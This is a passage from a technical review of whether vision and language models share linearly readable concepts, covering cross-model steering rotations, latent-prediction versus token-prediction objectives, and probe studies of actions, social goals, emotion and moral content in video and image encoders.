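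Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, describe the calculation. Let *h* be the activation at an inner layer and $h_L$ the activation at the last one. The Jacobian *J* is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of $h_L$ changes when each coordinate of *h* changes slightly, averaged over many texts. The model scores word *t* with an output vector $u_t$, much like the vector *g*(*y*) in the earlier equation for next-token prediction. The word's direction at the inner layer is then

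$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

Suppose *J* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and "elephant" has the output vector (1, 0). The direction for "elephant" is then (2, 1). A small step of (0.2, 0.1) along it changes the last layer by (0.5, 0.1) and raises the score for "elephant" by 0.5. A perpendicular step of the same length, (0.1, −0.2), changes the last layer by (0, −0.2) and does not change the score.

Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and moving along its directions changes the output by construction, at least for small steps in an average context. But it needs an output head, a final layer that gives each word or class a vector $u_t$. MAE, DINO and JEPA encoders have no outputs for named concepts, so someone must first add a classifier and train it on labels.

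### One rotation between language models and image classifiers

Murphy and Brostow call the set of these directions a model's J-space. They fitted a rotation *R* between the J-spaces of two models to bring each word's rotated vector, $Rv_t$, close to the other model's vector for the same word, and tested it on words they had left out. When they steered a language model with a vector rotated from a model of a different family, the side effects on other words resembled those of the receiving model's own vector. This resemblance was 92% of what the best linear map achieved. A similar rotation, fitted on activations for single words, also carried vectors for character traits between chat models, where they had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

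The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to the patch vectors of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. When they put two photographs side by side and changed the patch vectors of only one, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. Qwen3-VL had learned from images with text, so these results aren't evidence about vision models that learn without text.

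Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. They fitted rotations between the classifiers and 23 language models using almost 600 class names, then steered towards 120 other classes. The table gives the increase in the natural logarithm of the intended class's odds relative to the rest.

| Steering vector | Into image classifiers | Into language models |
|---|---|---|
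| Rotated from the other kind of model | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Best linear map from the other kind of model | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| The receiving model's own vector | 13.5 | 15.7 |

An increase of 3.1 multiplies the odds by about 20. Rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. Still, the rotated vectors had only 23% and 20% of the effect of the receiver's own vectors. About two thirds of the increase in the image classifiers also went to related classes, so a vector for one breed of dog largely represents "dog". The intended class came out ahead of all related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

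There is also no sign that J-space transfers better than ordinary activations here. Rotated activations had 26% of the native effect in the image classifiers and 44% in the language models. Although these classifiers never process text, language still influences their training. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, so the classifiers are rewarded for distinguishing between categories named by English nouns.

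### DINO and V-JEPA 2 give different results

DINO never receives those labels. Murphy and Brostow froze 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders, trained a linear classifier on each to recognise ImageNet classes, and compared them with the language models. The table gives mutual nearest-neighbour scores for 161 class names.

| Image model | Activations | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.227 | 0.245 |
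| DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a linear classifier | 0.215 | 0.140 |
| The same encoders with random blocks | – | 0.174 |

DINO's activations align with language almost as well as supervised classifiers' do, but its J-space aligns less well than that of networks with random weights. Larger DINO models do worse than smaller ones. The random networks score well above the shuffled baseline of 0.014, probably because their classifiers are still trained on labels and so learn which classes look alike. For example, many fish appear against blue backgrounds, and even random features preserve colour.

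DINO's linear classifier may create the mismatch. When all classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of a class's average by the within-class variance along that coordinate. If this variance is 1 for the first coordinate and 0.01 for the second, the classifier leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 100.

| Class | Average activation | Classifier's vector |
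|---|---|---|
| Husky | (2, 0.1) | (2, 10) |
| Malamute | (2, −0.1) | (2, −10) |
| Truck | (−2, 0.1) | (−2, 10) |

The activations for husky and malamute are nearly identical, with a cosine of 0.995. The classifier's vectors for the two breeds have a cosine of −0.92, while its vectors for husky and truck have a cosine of 0.92. The breeds' vectors differ so much because telling a husky from a malamute requires a large weight on the small difference between their activations. If a network is trained on labels from the start, its encoder can learn to enlarge that difference instead. A frozen encoder can't, so its classifier's vectors may be a poor guide to how it arranges concepts. Nobody has tested whether this explains DINO's low score.

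V-JEPA 2 gave the opposite result, even though its encoder also learned without labels. Meta released the model with an attentive probe for hand actions, and Murphy and Brostow traced each action's output vector back through this probe into the encoder. The resulting J-space agreed with those of two supervised video models about as well as those two agreed with each other. A rotation fitted on 139 actions steered the other 35 in both directions as effectively as the best linear map, and shuffling the actions removed the effect.

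The two tests differ in several ways, any of which could explain this. V-JEPA 2's classifier is an attentive probe, which can rearrange the encoder's output as it learns the labels, so some of the agreement may come from the classifier. Replacing the encoder's blocks with random ones sharply reduced the alignment, which shows that the encoder matters. But a trained classifier would produce disordered directions from such unfamiliar input whatever the source of the agreement.

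Murphy and Brostow also used different kinds of models for comparison, matching DINO with language models but V-JEPA 2 only with video models that had learned the same 174 labels. Models of the same modality agree far more than a vision model and a language model do (about 0.5 versus 0.14 on Wikipedia pictures). It would help to give DINOv2 a classifier with attention layers, compare DINOv2 with supervised image classifiers, and compare V-JEPA 2 with language models. Without these tests, the results don't show that V-JEPA 2's encoder is organised more like a language model than DINO's is.

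### Three meanings of "the same structure"

The claim that vision and language models share a semantic structure can mean that concepts have similar neighbours, directions or effects in both. Evidence for one of these similarities isn't evidence for the others.

Concepts can have the same nearest neighbours in two models even if the directions between them differ. Suppose one model places "small", "medium" and "large" at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and another places them at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In both, "medium" is the nearest neighbour of "small" and of "large". But only the first model has a single direction for "larger". In the second, the step from "small" to "medium" is perpendicular to the step from "medium" to "large", and rotating the space doesn't change that angle. Most of the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis is about neighbours, and it is strongest for broad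 categories.

A stronger claim is that vision and language models share directions up to a rotation, which would let people carry a concept from a language model to a vision model. The captions from DINO embeddings support this for the content of everyday photographs, but the support is limited because the correspondence was loose, with an average cosine of 0.3. Correlations between the matched image and text embeddings were also concentrated in a few dozen directions, falling from 0.70 along the text encoder's main direction to about 0.1 by the 60th.

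For steering, a rotated vector must have the same effect on outputs as a native one. In image classifiers trained on labels, rotated vectors have a modest 20 to 23% of the native effect. For DINO, MAE and JEPA encoders, the effect may depend on which output someone attaches. A rotated vector for "harm" might point towards dangerous scenes in DINOv2's space, but confirming that would require labelled pictures or a system that acts on the representation.

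## Changing the objective while keeping the data: text and game experiments

DINOv2 and GPT-style language models differ in both training data and objective. If a concept is easier to read from one than from the other, either could be the reason. Text might produce linear concepts under any objective, because words already divide the world into categories. Or token prediction might produce them from any data, because its softmax compares tokens linearly.

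Changing one factor while keeping the other fixed would separate these explanations. Researchers have tried this with text, game screens and photographs, though few of these experiments keep everything else equal.

### Replacing token prediction on text

In the most direct experiment, Dinh and Vo (2026, *The JEPA Paradox in Language*) trained a text encoder on latent prediction alone. They applied I-JEPA's method to sentences, hiding words instead of image blocks. For comparison, they trained BERT, which predicts the hidden words themselves, on the same 3 million sentences. With both encoders frozen, BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81.9% accuracy, while the latent-prediction encoder scored 50.0%, the same as guessing.

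Dinh and Vo attribute the failure to the squared-error loss. Suppose two words fit a gap equally well, and the target encoder places them at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The predictor's best prediction is the average, (0, 0), which leaves an error of 1. If the encoder moves the words to (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), the error falls to 0.01, so training pushes the encoder to make the words harder to tell apart. Token prediction doesn't create this pressure, because the model can give each word a probability of one half. The same method trained stably on photographs, where the surroundings usually make a hidden patch less uncertain.

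This problem doesn't affect every kind of latent prediction on text. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on latent prediction alone, using LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint instead of a slowly updated teacher, and only a few runs collapsed. They trained a 33-million-parameter encoder on captions of 29,000 photographs and varied the training task. The first score in the table measures how much the scene, rather than the wording, determines the encoder's 32 main directions, where 1 means entirely. The second is how often the right caption, out of 1,000, is the closest to a photograph's rotated DINOv2 embedding.

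| Training task | Determined by scene | Right caption first |
|---|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.80 | 24.6% |
| Match masked copies of one caption | 0.66 | 13.3% |
| Predict the next token | 0.61 | 11.8% |

Matching masked copies of a caption did only slightly better than predicting its next token, while matching different captions of the same photograph did much better. Those pairs add information about which captions belong together, but next-token prediction reached only 13.7% when it was also given captions in pairs. With a larger encoder and the texts of 940 million web images, next-token prediction agreed with DINOv2 more than masked-copy matching did. Latent prediction therefore had no consistent advantage by itself. These scores measure agreement with a vision model, not whether a linear probe can read a labelled concept.

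### Adding latent prediction to token prediction

Other researchers keep the token loss. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, fine-tuned language models on pairs such as an English description and the regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that matches it. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{description})),\ \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

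where Enc is the last layer's vector for the final token and *d* falls as cosine similarity rises. The language model also serves as the predictor, by processing up to four extra tokens after the description. Without extra tokens, the description's own embedding is the prediction.

The baseline was trained on the same pairs without the latent loss. Adding this loss raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at writing regular expressions from 57.3% to 71.5%. Three other small models gained between 0.4 and 13 points. Next-token training alone left the latent loss unchanged, so it didn't bring the two embeddings together.

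Huang and colleagues then looked for the single matrix that best turns description embeddings into code embeddings. The remaining error was 3,035 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 4 after LLM-JEPA, so they concluded that the mapping had become almost linear.

The training loss encourages this result. Without extra tokens, the loss is lowest when the two embeddings point the same way, and then the mapping is close to the identity. The error also isn't scaled by how much the embeddings vary. If all descriptions shared one embedding and all pieces of code shared another, a matrix could map between them perfectly, although neither embedding would carry any information. The higher accuracy doesn't rule out that the embeddings lost some information in this way, because the model can attend to every word of the description while it writes. Even informative embeddings could both store a concept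 in the same nonlinear form. Linear probes for a property of the patterns, such as whether they exclude a word, would be a better test of linear readability.

When Huang and colleagues removed the token loss, the model produced only empty output. This shows that the model needs the token loss to generate text, but a probe might still have read concepts from its embeddings. Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) replay stored training pairs in a follow-up, *ER-JEPA*, and warn that closely aligned views don't guarantee accurate predictions.

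Linear probes do appear in Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*. Boukhari trained two text encoders of the same design, with vectors of 512 numbers, for three passes over Wikipedia articles. One predicted hidden words. The other, a hybrid, also predicted the representations of hidden blocks of text, with the loss

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{latent}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{words}}$$

Training also adjusts λ, and can lower the total loss by shifting weight to whichever loss is smaller. Assigning equal probability to all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary gives a word loss of about 10.3, while the latent loss can't exceed 2. The balance between the two therefore depends partly on their scales. No encoder was trained on latent prediction alone.

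| Test on frozen encoders | Hybrid | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Paraphrase, F1 | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Entailment, accuracy | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Similarity, rank correlation | 0.281 | 0.283 |

Neither encoder was consistently better. Boukhari emphasises differences in geometry instead, especially in uniformity, which measures how widely sentence vectors spread out once scaled to length one:

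$$U = \log\ \text{average of}\ e^{-2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$$

On the sentiment data, *U* was −0.16 for the hybrid and −0.05 for the other encoder. If every pair of sentences had the same cosine *c*, *U* would equal −4(1 − *c*), which gives cosines of 0.96 and 0.99. Both encoders therefore mapped the sentences into a narrow cone. Uniformity is also a poor measure of linear readability, because adding one constant vector to every representation can change *U* a great deal, but a linear probe can cancel that vector with its offset *b*.

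Effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions that carry the variance, was nearly the same when Boukhari averaged the token vectors (242 for the hybrid and 249 for the other model). The clearest effect of adding latent prediction was to make word identity harder to read. With one way of combining the token vectors, linear probes for a sentence's most frequent token did 5 to 9 points worse on the hybrid, while probes for meaning scored about the same. With plain averaging, the difference in the word probes shrank to between 1 and 4 points on four of the five datasets.

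Changing which tokens a model must predict has a clearer effect. *LightMTP* (2026) compares ordinary language models with models that predict several upcoming tokens. Linear probes on the frozen last layer predicted later tokens more accurately from the multi-token models, but were often less accurate on the very next token. One multi-token model had no advantage for tokens 12 or more positions ahead. The objective can evidently change what is linearly readable, even when every model predicts tokens.

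### Two models of the same games

Video games make probing easier because the game's memory records where each object is. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 discrete tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a GPT-style transformer predicts the tokens that follow. This is a language model's objective applied to game screens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which generates the next screen by gradually removing noise.

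Zhang fitted linear and MLP probes to 10,000 frames per game. The table gives R² at the best layer.

| Variable | IRIS, linear | IRIS, MLP | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball's horizontal position | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Breakout, ball's vertical position | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Breakout, paddle and score | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
| Pong, ball's position | 0.97 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

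At the best layers, the MLP probes scored at most 0.10 higher than the linear probes, so these layers stored the ball's position in a nearly linear form. The paddle and score results are less informative, because a linear probe could read both almost perfectly from raw pixels. In other layers of DIAMOND, the encoding was far from linear. At one late layer in Breakout, the MLP probe scored 0.91 for the ball's horizontal position, while the linear probe scored −0.27, which is worse than always guessing the average.

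Most of the linear structure in IRIS came from learning to reconstruct screens rather than from predicting tokens. The autoencoder that turns screens into tokens already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts tokens raised it by only 0.02.

Zhang also added multiples α of a probe's direction to the activations in IRIS's transformer and measured how much the predicted token probabilities changed, using the KL divergence. This change had a correlation of 0.97 with α, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these directions. However, for small pushes along almost any direction, the KL divergence grows in proportion to α². Over evenly spaced values of α starting at zero, α and α² also have a correlation of 0.97, so a random direction could score just as well.

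A stronger test checks whether the predictions change in the right way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) did this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They added a direction that changes who owns a piece, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. The equivalent for IRIS would be to shift the ball left and check whether it appears further left on the next screen.

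*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) studies a game model that, unlike IRIS and DIAMOND, predicts latents. Adding a linear probe's error to the training loss made the player's height, velocity and rotation easier to decode, so latent prediction alone had not made them as readable as they could be.

### The same objective on different images

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) kept DINOv2's objective and changed the images. They trained encoders with 1 to 3 billion parameters on either ImageNet or 2 billion varied web images. The web-trained encoders scored higher with a linear probe even on ImageNet's own categories, and only they improved with size. The amount of training also differed, since the ImageNet encoders processed fewer than 400 million images, counting repeats, in 300 passes over the dataset.

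They also trained CLIP on the same web images with captions. To compare the encoders, they connected each one to a language model, which they fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures. The encoders trained without captions, called Web-DINO, matched or beat CLIP on average when they had 5 billion parameters or more. The table compares the largest Web-DINO with published encoders, including MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP. The last three columns show results from linear probes, and lower depth errors are better.

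| Encoder | Questions | ImageNet | ADE20K | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 518-pixel version | 47.9 | 86.0 | 49.0 | 0.344 |
| Web-DINO, 518-pixel version | 59.9 | 86.4 | 42.6 | 0.490 |
| Web-DINO, 224-pixel version | 55.2 | 86.5 | 42.1 | 0.491 |
| MetaCLIP, 224-pixel version | 54.8 | 86.4 | 38.0 | 0.524 |

Language models answered far more questions correctly with Web-DINO's features than with DINOv2's, but linear probes predicted segmentation and depth less accurately from Web-DINO's features. DINOv2 may do better on segmentation and depth because its training images resemble the benchmark images. The question scores don't reliably measure linear readability, because a nonlinear adapter and a fine-tuned language model process the encoder's output.

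Much of Web-DINO's gap to CLIP came from questions about charts and printed text, on which the 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 26.8% and CLIP 36.1%. When Fan and colleagues trained Web-DINO only on the 1.3% of images that show charts, tables or documents, repeating them to keep the amount of training equal, it scored 40.4%. Web-DINO never received captions, but it did learn from text that appeared in the images.

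The objective still mattered when the training data didn't change. Masked autoencoders trained on the same 2 billion web images as Web-DINO did better on questions about charts and printed text, but worse on other questions.

### The missing comparison

The game results show that a model can store variables almost linearly without learning from text or predicting latents. Fan and colleagues show that the choice of training images can change what a model learns under the same objective. But none of these studies shows whether replacing token prediction with latent prediction makes labelled concepts more or less linear.

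Balestriero and LeCun have already trained three text encoders on the same captions, so researchers could fit linear and MLP probes for labelled concepts to each of them. The encoders would still differ in more than their objective, because the next-token encoder can attend only to earlier words. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) similarly fits linear probes to a GPT and a next-latent model trained on the same short stories, but these probes predict upcoming tokens rather than concepts.

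A complete test would train four encoders of the same size, one for each combination of objective (token prediction or latent prediction) and data (text or images). An autoencoder could turn the images into tokens, as in IRIS, and both image encoders would receive those tokens as input. All four encoders would then be tested with the same probes for concepts that appear in both captions and photographs, such as a dog or a person falling. If these concepts were more linear under token prediction for both text and images, the objective would be the likely cause, and if they were more linear in text than in images under both objectives, the likely cause would be the data.

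## Agents, goals, emotion and harm: what has been read from vision-only models

Most of the concepts so far are physical, such as object categories, depth, position and motion. Monitoring a robot or a security camera also requires knowing whether a person is present, what that person is trying to do, and whether anyone is getting hurt. The less a concept depends on what is visible, the less evidence there is that vision-only encoders represent it.

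### Six concepts and how to test for them

The table orders six concepts by how much they depend on things a camera doesn't record.

| Concept | Suitable test | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person or animal is present | Similar scenes with and without one | A single image |
| An action is under way | The same people and objects, but different actions | Several frames |
| Someone is pursuing a goal | Move the target and check whether the model expects the person to follow it | Earlier behaviour |
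| The intention differs although the movement is the same | Identical movements in different contexts | Events before or after, sometimes speech |
| Someone is being harmed | The same force, tools and setting, but a different effect on the person | Injury or distress, sometimes what the person wants |
| The harm is wrong | The same harm with and without consent or a good reason | Consent, reasons and social norms |

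An encoder maps two pixel-identical clips to the same vector, so no probe can tell them apart. A silent clip of a tattooist at work looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to the design. A vision-only encoder can therefore represent only the visible signs of consent and norms. People also disagree about what is wrong, so the correct label for a clip can depend on who is asked.

### People and actions

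Linear probes can detect many animals. A linear probe on DINOv2 classifies about 86% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and hundreds of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are animals. But such a probe recognises what animals look like, which isn't quite the same as recognising an agent. A toy dog looks like an animal but doesn't act, while people readily describe two moving triangles as chasing each other, even though triangles don't look like animals.

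Actions are also linearly readable to some extent. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, fitted a linear probe to the averaged patch vectors of a Base V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. The probe assigned 78.2% of clips to the correct one of 101 human actions. TimeSformer, a video model trained on labelled actions, reached 95.8%. Scenery can help on this test, because some actions, such as swimming and bowling, usually happen in recognisable places.

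Alrasheed and colleagues built a stricter test from kitchen videos, using 17 pairs of opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. Linear probes scored 68% on V-JEPA, 66% on V-JEPA 2 and 57% on VideoMAEv2, where guessing scores 50%. Their first version of the test had paired actions such as taking a plate and taking a cup. VideoMAEv2 separated these pairs, which were meant to be hard, better than the easy ones, because the object alone revealed the action. The improved pairs still contain a clue, since the fridge ends up open in one clip and closed in the other.

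### Anticipating the next action

V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 do well at predicting what a person is about to do, although the evidence comes from attentive probes rather than linear ones. Mur-Labadia and colleagues tested both models on two collections of video from wearable cameras. In one of them, EPIC-KITCHENS, each clip stops one second before an action begins, and the probe predicts the action from 3,568 combinations of verb and noun. The correct action was among the top five guesses 40.8% of the time for the largest V-JEPA 2.1 model and 39.7% for V-JEPA 2. The best earlier system, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%.

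The second collection, Ego4D, requires more detailed predictions. The system has to draw a box around the object the person will touch next, name the object and the action, and predict the moment of contact to within a quarter of a second. The table gives average precision, a score that rewards correct guesses made with high confidence.

| Encoder | Box | Box and object | Box and action | Box and time | Everything |
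|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 1 billion parameters | 47.8 | 38.1 | 23.6 | 14.1 | 5.7 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | 50.2 | 40.9 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 5.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, 1 billion | 45.7 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 6.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 2 billion | 50.7 | 39.3 | 25.8 | 20.2 | 8.2 |

DINOv3 was slightly better at naming the object, while V-JEPA 2.1 was much better at predicting when contact would occur. This would be expected if V-JEPA's advantage came from motion, because the speed of an approaching hand indicates when it will arrive. Mur-Labadia and colleagues describe the task as forecasting a person's intentions, but a system could do well by extrapolating the hand's path without representing why the hand is moving.

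Neither test shows that upcoming actions are linearly readable, because the EPIC-KITCHENS probe also received the output of V-JEPA's predictor, and the Ego4D system combined a four-layer attentive probe with an object detector.

### Goals, paths and hostile triangles

Psychologists have tested whether infants understand the goal of a reach or only its path. An infant watches someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys, and then the toys swap places. An observer who has understood the goal expects the person to reach for the same toy in its new position, while one who has learned only the movement expects the old path. Infants tend to look longer when the person reaches for the other toy.

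Two benchmarks from 2021, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, adapt tests of this kind for AI models. Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) cite both in *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* as evidence that AI models struggle to match infants. Both benchmarks are older than V-JEPA, though. V-JEPA's predictor would suit them well, because Garrido and colleagues' measure of surprise at impossible events could also be applied to a reach for the wrong toy. None of the studies in this section reports such a test.

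Recognising agents can help a network predict their behaviour. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants*, a 2025 study of how early concepts support later ones, compares two similar networks. One learned which things are animate before it learned to predict what they would do, and the other learned both together. The first was more accurate and needed less data. These networks were taught the concept of animacy, so the result doesn't show that DINO or a JEPA acquires it unaided.

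The closest test of a JEPA for social goals is by Garcia and Isik, who used PHASE, a set of animations in which two geometric shapes move among walls and objects, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering each other. They trained a linear probe on 400 clips and tested it on classifying 100 others as friendly, neutral or adversarial.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% |
| Earlier network trained on the pixels | 48% |
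| V-JEPA 2.1, Base | 55% |
| Network given exact positions and velocities | 76% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, Base, tuned on human judgments | 81% |
| Average human agreement | about 83% |

With 100 test clips, the margin of error for the 55% is about 10 points either way, so the original encoder is clearly better than guessing but not clearly better than the earlier network. The animations contain no faces, blood or weapons, so the probe can't have used them, but it could have used simpler features of the movement, such as how often the shapes collide.

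Helping is difficult to read linearly for the same reason as the case of the ball and the brick in IntPhys 2. Whether pushing a ball to the left is friendly or hostile depends on the other shape's goal for the ball, so the encoder has to combine the direction of the push with that goal before a linear probe can succeed.

Garcia and Isik tuned the encoder in the table on the choices of 245 people, who watched three clips of everyday interactions at a time and picked the odd one out. They adjusted fewer than 2% of the encoder's parameters so that its distances would match these choices. They conclude that the social information was already latent in the encoder. This is plausible because tuning on 200 clips of real people improved the results on animated shapes, which the encoder can hardly have learned about from those clips. An MLP or attentive probe on the original encoder would test this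 explanation. If the information was already there in nonlinear form, the probe should score close to 81%.

### The same movement with a different intention

Something-Something v2 includes clips of people pretending to do things, such as reaching for a cup but never grasping it. Alrasheed and colleagues tested models on 1,992 of these clips, covering 22 kinds of pretence, and found that V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 were more accurate than VideoMAEv2 on almost every kind. The gap was largest where the main clue was the lack of contact, as when someone tilts a bottle and nothing flows. The readout was again an attentive probe, with about 16 million parameters.

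These clips come closer than the others to holding movement fixed while the intention changes. However, a probe can classify them without representing intentions, because a cup that somebody really picks up leaves the table. The labels weren't designed to separate intentions either. One category is "pretending or trying and failing to twist something", which groups people who are pretending with people who are really trying. That category was among the three hardest for all four encoders.

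A test of intention would have to keep the physical outcome the same. For example, a person might knock a glass off a table on purpose or by accident, with the same arm movement and the same broken glass. Only the context would differ, such as whether the person had looked at the glass beforehand.

### Ratings of social interaction

Garcia, McMahon and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of vision and language models on social scenes. They used an existing collection of 250 silent three-second clips of two people. At least ten viewers had rated each clip for features such as the size of the scene, whether the people were facing each other, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. The researchers used linear regression to predict the average ratings from 348 image models, 8 video models, and language models that received written captions. They fitted each regression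 on 200 clips and tested it on the other 50, with the agreement between raters as the ceiling on prediction accuracy.

Many vision models reached the ceiling for predicting the size of the scene. A language model was the best model for every social and action rating, and all the models fell short of human agreement on most of them. Language models were better on average than both image and video models at predicting whether people were acting jointly and how arousing the scene was. The average difference wasn't significant for communication. Self-supervised image models did about as well as those trained on labels.

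The comparison gives the language models an advantage, because people wrote the captions after watching the clips. Someone who writes "two friends are talking" has already done the social perception that the vision model has to do from pixels. The captioning instructions also called for "the actions and interactions of the people". Shuffling the words of the captions made little difference for most ratings, so the language models may have needed little more than the nouns and verbs that the caption writers chose.

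The small number of clips is a disadvantage for the vision models too. Garcia and colleagues compressed each layer to about 4,700 numbers, which is a lot of inputs for a regression fitted on 200 examples. A low score could mean that the information is missing, or that there was too little data for the regression to detect it.

In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) predicted the same ratings with a regression that used only the estimated 3D positions of 45 body joints per person. The regression outperformed 99% of more than 350 vision models at predicting whether people were facing each other, and 76% at predicting whether they were communicating. Only the advantage for facing was statistically significant.

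Qin and Isik then reduced the coordinates to 12 numbers giving each person's position and facing direction, which lowered the average correlation with the ratings by only 0.03. When they also removed depth, the correlation was 0.29 lower than with the full coordinates. Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models' representations raised their correlation with the ratings by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communication, so most of the models' representations didn't contain this information in a form that the regression could use.

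A probe for "communicating" might therefore detect only that two people are standing close together and facing each other. Such a probe could mistake silent strangers in a lift for people communicating, and miss friends who are talking while looking out of a window. Qin and Isik suggest that motives and intentions probably require more than these features.

### How V-JEPA groups social scenes

Garcia and Isik used the same 250 clips to compare 14 vision encoders with people's odd-one-out choices. The table shows the share of the variation in human similarity judgments explained by the distances between each model's vectors.

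| Model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Large | 0.052 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, Base | 0.058 |
| V-JEPA 2, Large | 0.087 |
| VideoMAE, Base | 0.087 |
| X3D-M, trained on labelled actions | 0.124 |
| Best language model, given captions | 0.134 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, Base, tuned on human judgments | 0.165 |

Predicting representations gave V-JEPA no advantage over VideoMAE here. But the test uses the overall distances between vectors, and features such as scenery can dominate those distances. A linear probe can ignore such features, so a low score on this test doesn't rule out a direction for a social concept. In fact, probes on V-JEPA 2.1 predicted pleasantness, arousal and dominance (which person has more power) better after the tuning, although the model had received no labels for them.

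The tuned encoder is probably further from human judgments than Garcia and Isik report. They conclude that it reaches 78% of a ceiling of 0.213, which is the square of the estimated correlation (about 0.46) between two sets of human judgments. Both sets are noisy, but a perfect model's predictions would not be. By the standard formula, such a model would correlate with the judgments at √0.46, or about 0.68, and would explain 0.46 of their variance. The tuned encoder reaches about 36% of that.

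These three studies come from the same laboratory and use the same 250 clips, so they are not independent evidence about social scenes in general.

### Emotion

People's feelings about photographs can be predicted well from vision-only models. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes that hundreds of viewers had rated for arousal, valence (how pleasant the picture is) and beauty. For each of 180 models, they fitted a linear regression to every layer, predicted each photograph's rating from a regression fitted to the others, and kept the layer that predicted best. The table gives the averages for 72 models trained to recognise objects.

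| Rating | Correlation with viewers' average | Ceiling | Share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.69 | 0.96 | 51% |
| Valence | 0.66 | 0.99 | 45% |
| Beauty | 0.75 | 0.99 | 57% |

Across all the ratings, 22 self-supervised models did as well as the models trained with category labels, with average correlations of 0.688 and 0.685 respectively. Every trained object-recognition model beat its untrained version, so the regression's accuracy depended partly on what the models had learned from images.

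For arousal, the average model's predictions were closer to the group's average than were the ratings of 78% of individual viewers, but for valence the figure was only 17%. The models' average correlation was also lower for photographs of people (0.61), the most important category for detecting harm, than for landscapes (0.76).

Conwell and colleagues also tested whether a regression fitted to beauty ratings for one kind of picture works on another. Within a separate collection, predictions for faces had a correlation of 0.88 with viewers' ratings. When the regression fitted to those faces was applied to the 900 photographs, the average correlation was only 0.06. A regression fitted to landscapes transferred better, at 0.31. The face regression had evidently captured what makes faces attractive rather than a general direction for beauty. A probe for harm could fail in the same way if its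 examples were all of one kind.

These ratings also describe the viewer's feelings, which can differ from those of the people in the picture. Viewers may find a photograph of rotting food unpleasant even though nobody in it is in distress, and they may enjoy a photograph of a boxing match. Valence is therefore at best a rough substitute for harm.

### Moral content and the role of language

Most work on moral content uses the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a collection of photographs with human moral ratings. *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) compare CLIP on these photographs with models pretrained on ImageNet. In the 2022 study, linear probes on models trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet categories had low precision and recall in detecting inappropriate images. CLIP did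 better, and without any training examples from SMID it matched ImageNet models whose probes were trained on 1,506 of the photographs.

Both studies attribute CLIP's advantage to language, since captions often mention what people find offensive. But CLIP also learned from about 400 million images, while the standard ImageNet collection has little more than a million. Conwell and colleagues' results on emotion suggest that the amount of training data matters. Their best CLIP model explained 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 69% for the best self-supervised model. But among models trained on the same 15 million images, language supervision added only 4 to 5 points at two model sizes and nothing at a third. A fair test on SMID would compare CLIP with Web-DINO, which Fan and colleagues trained on the same kind of web images without captions.

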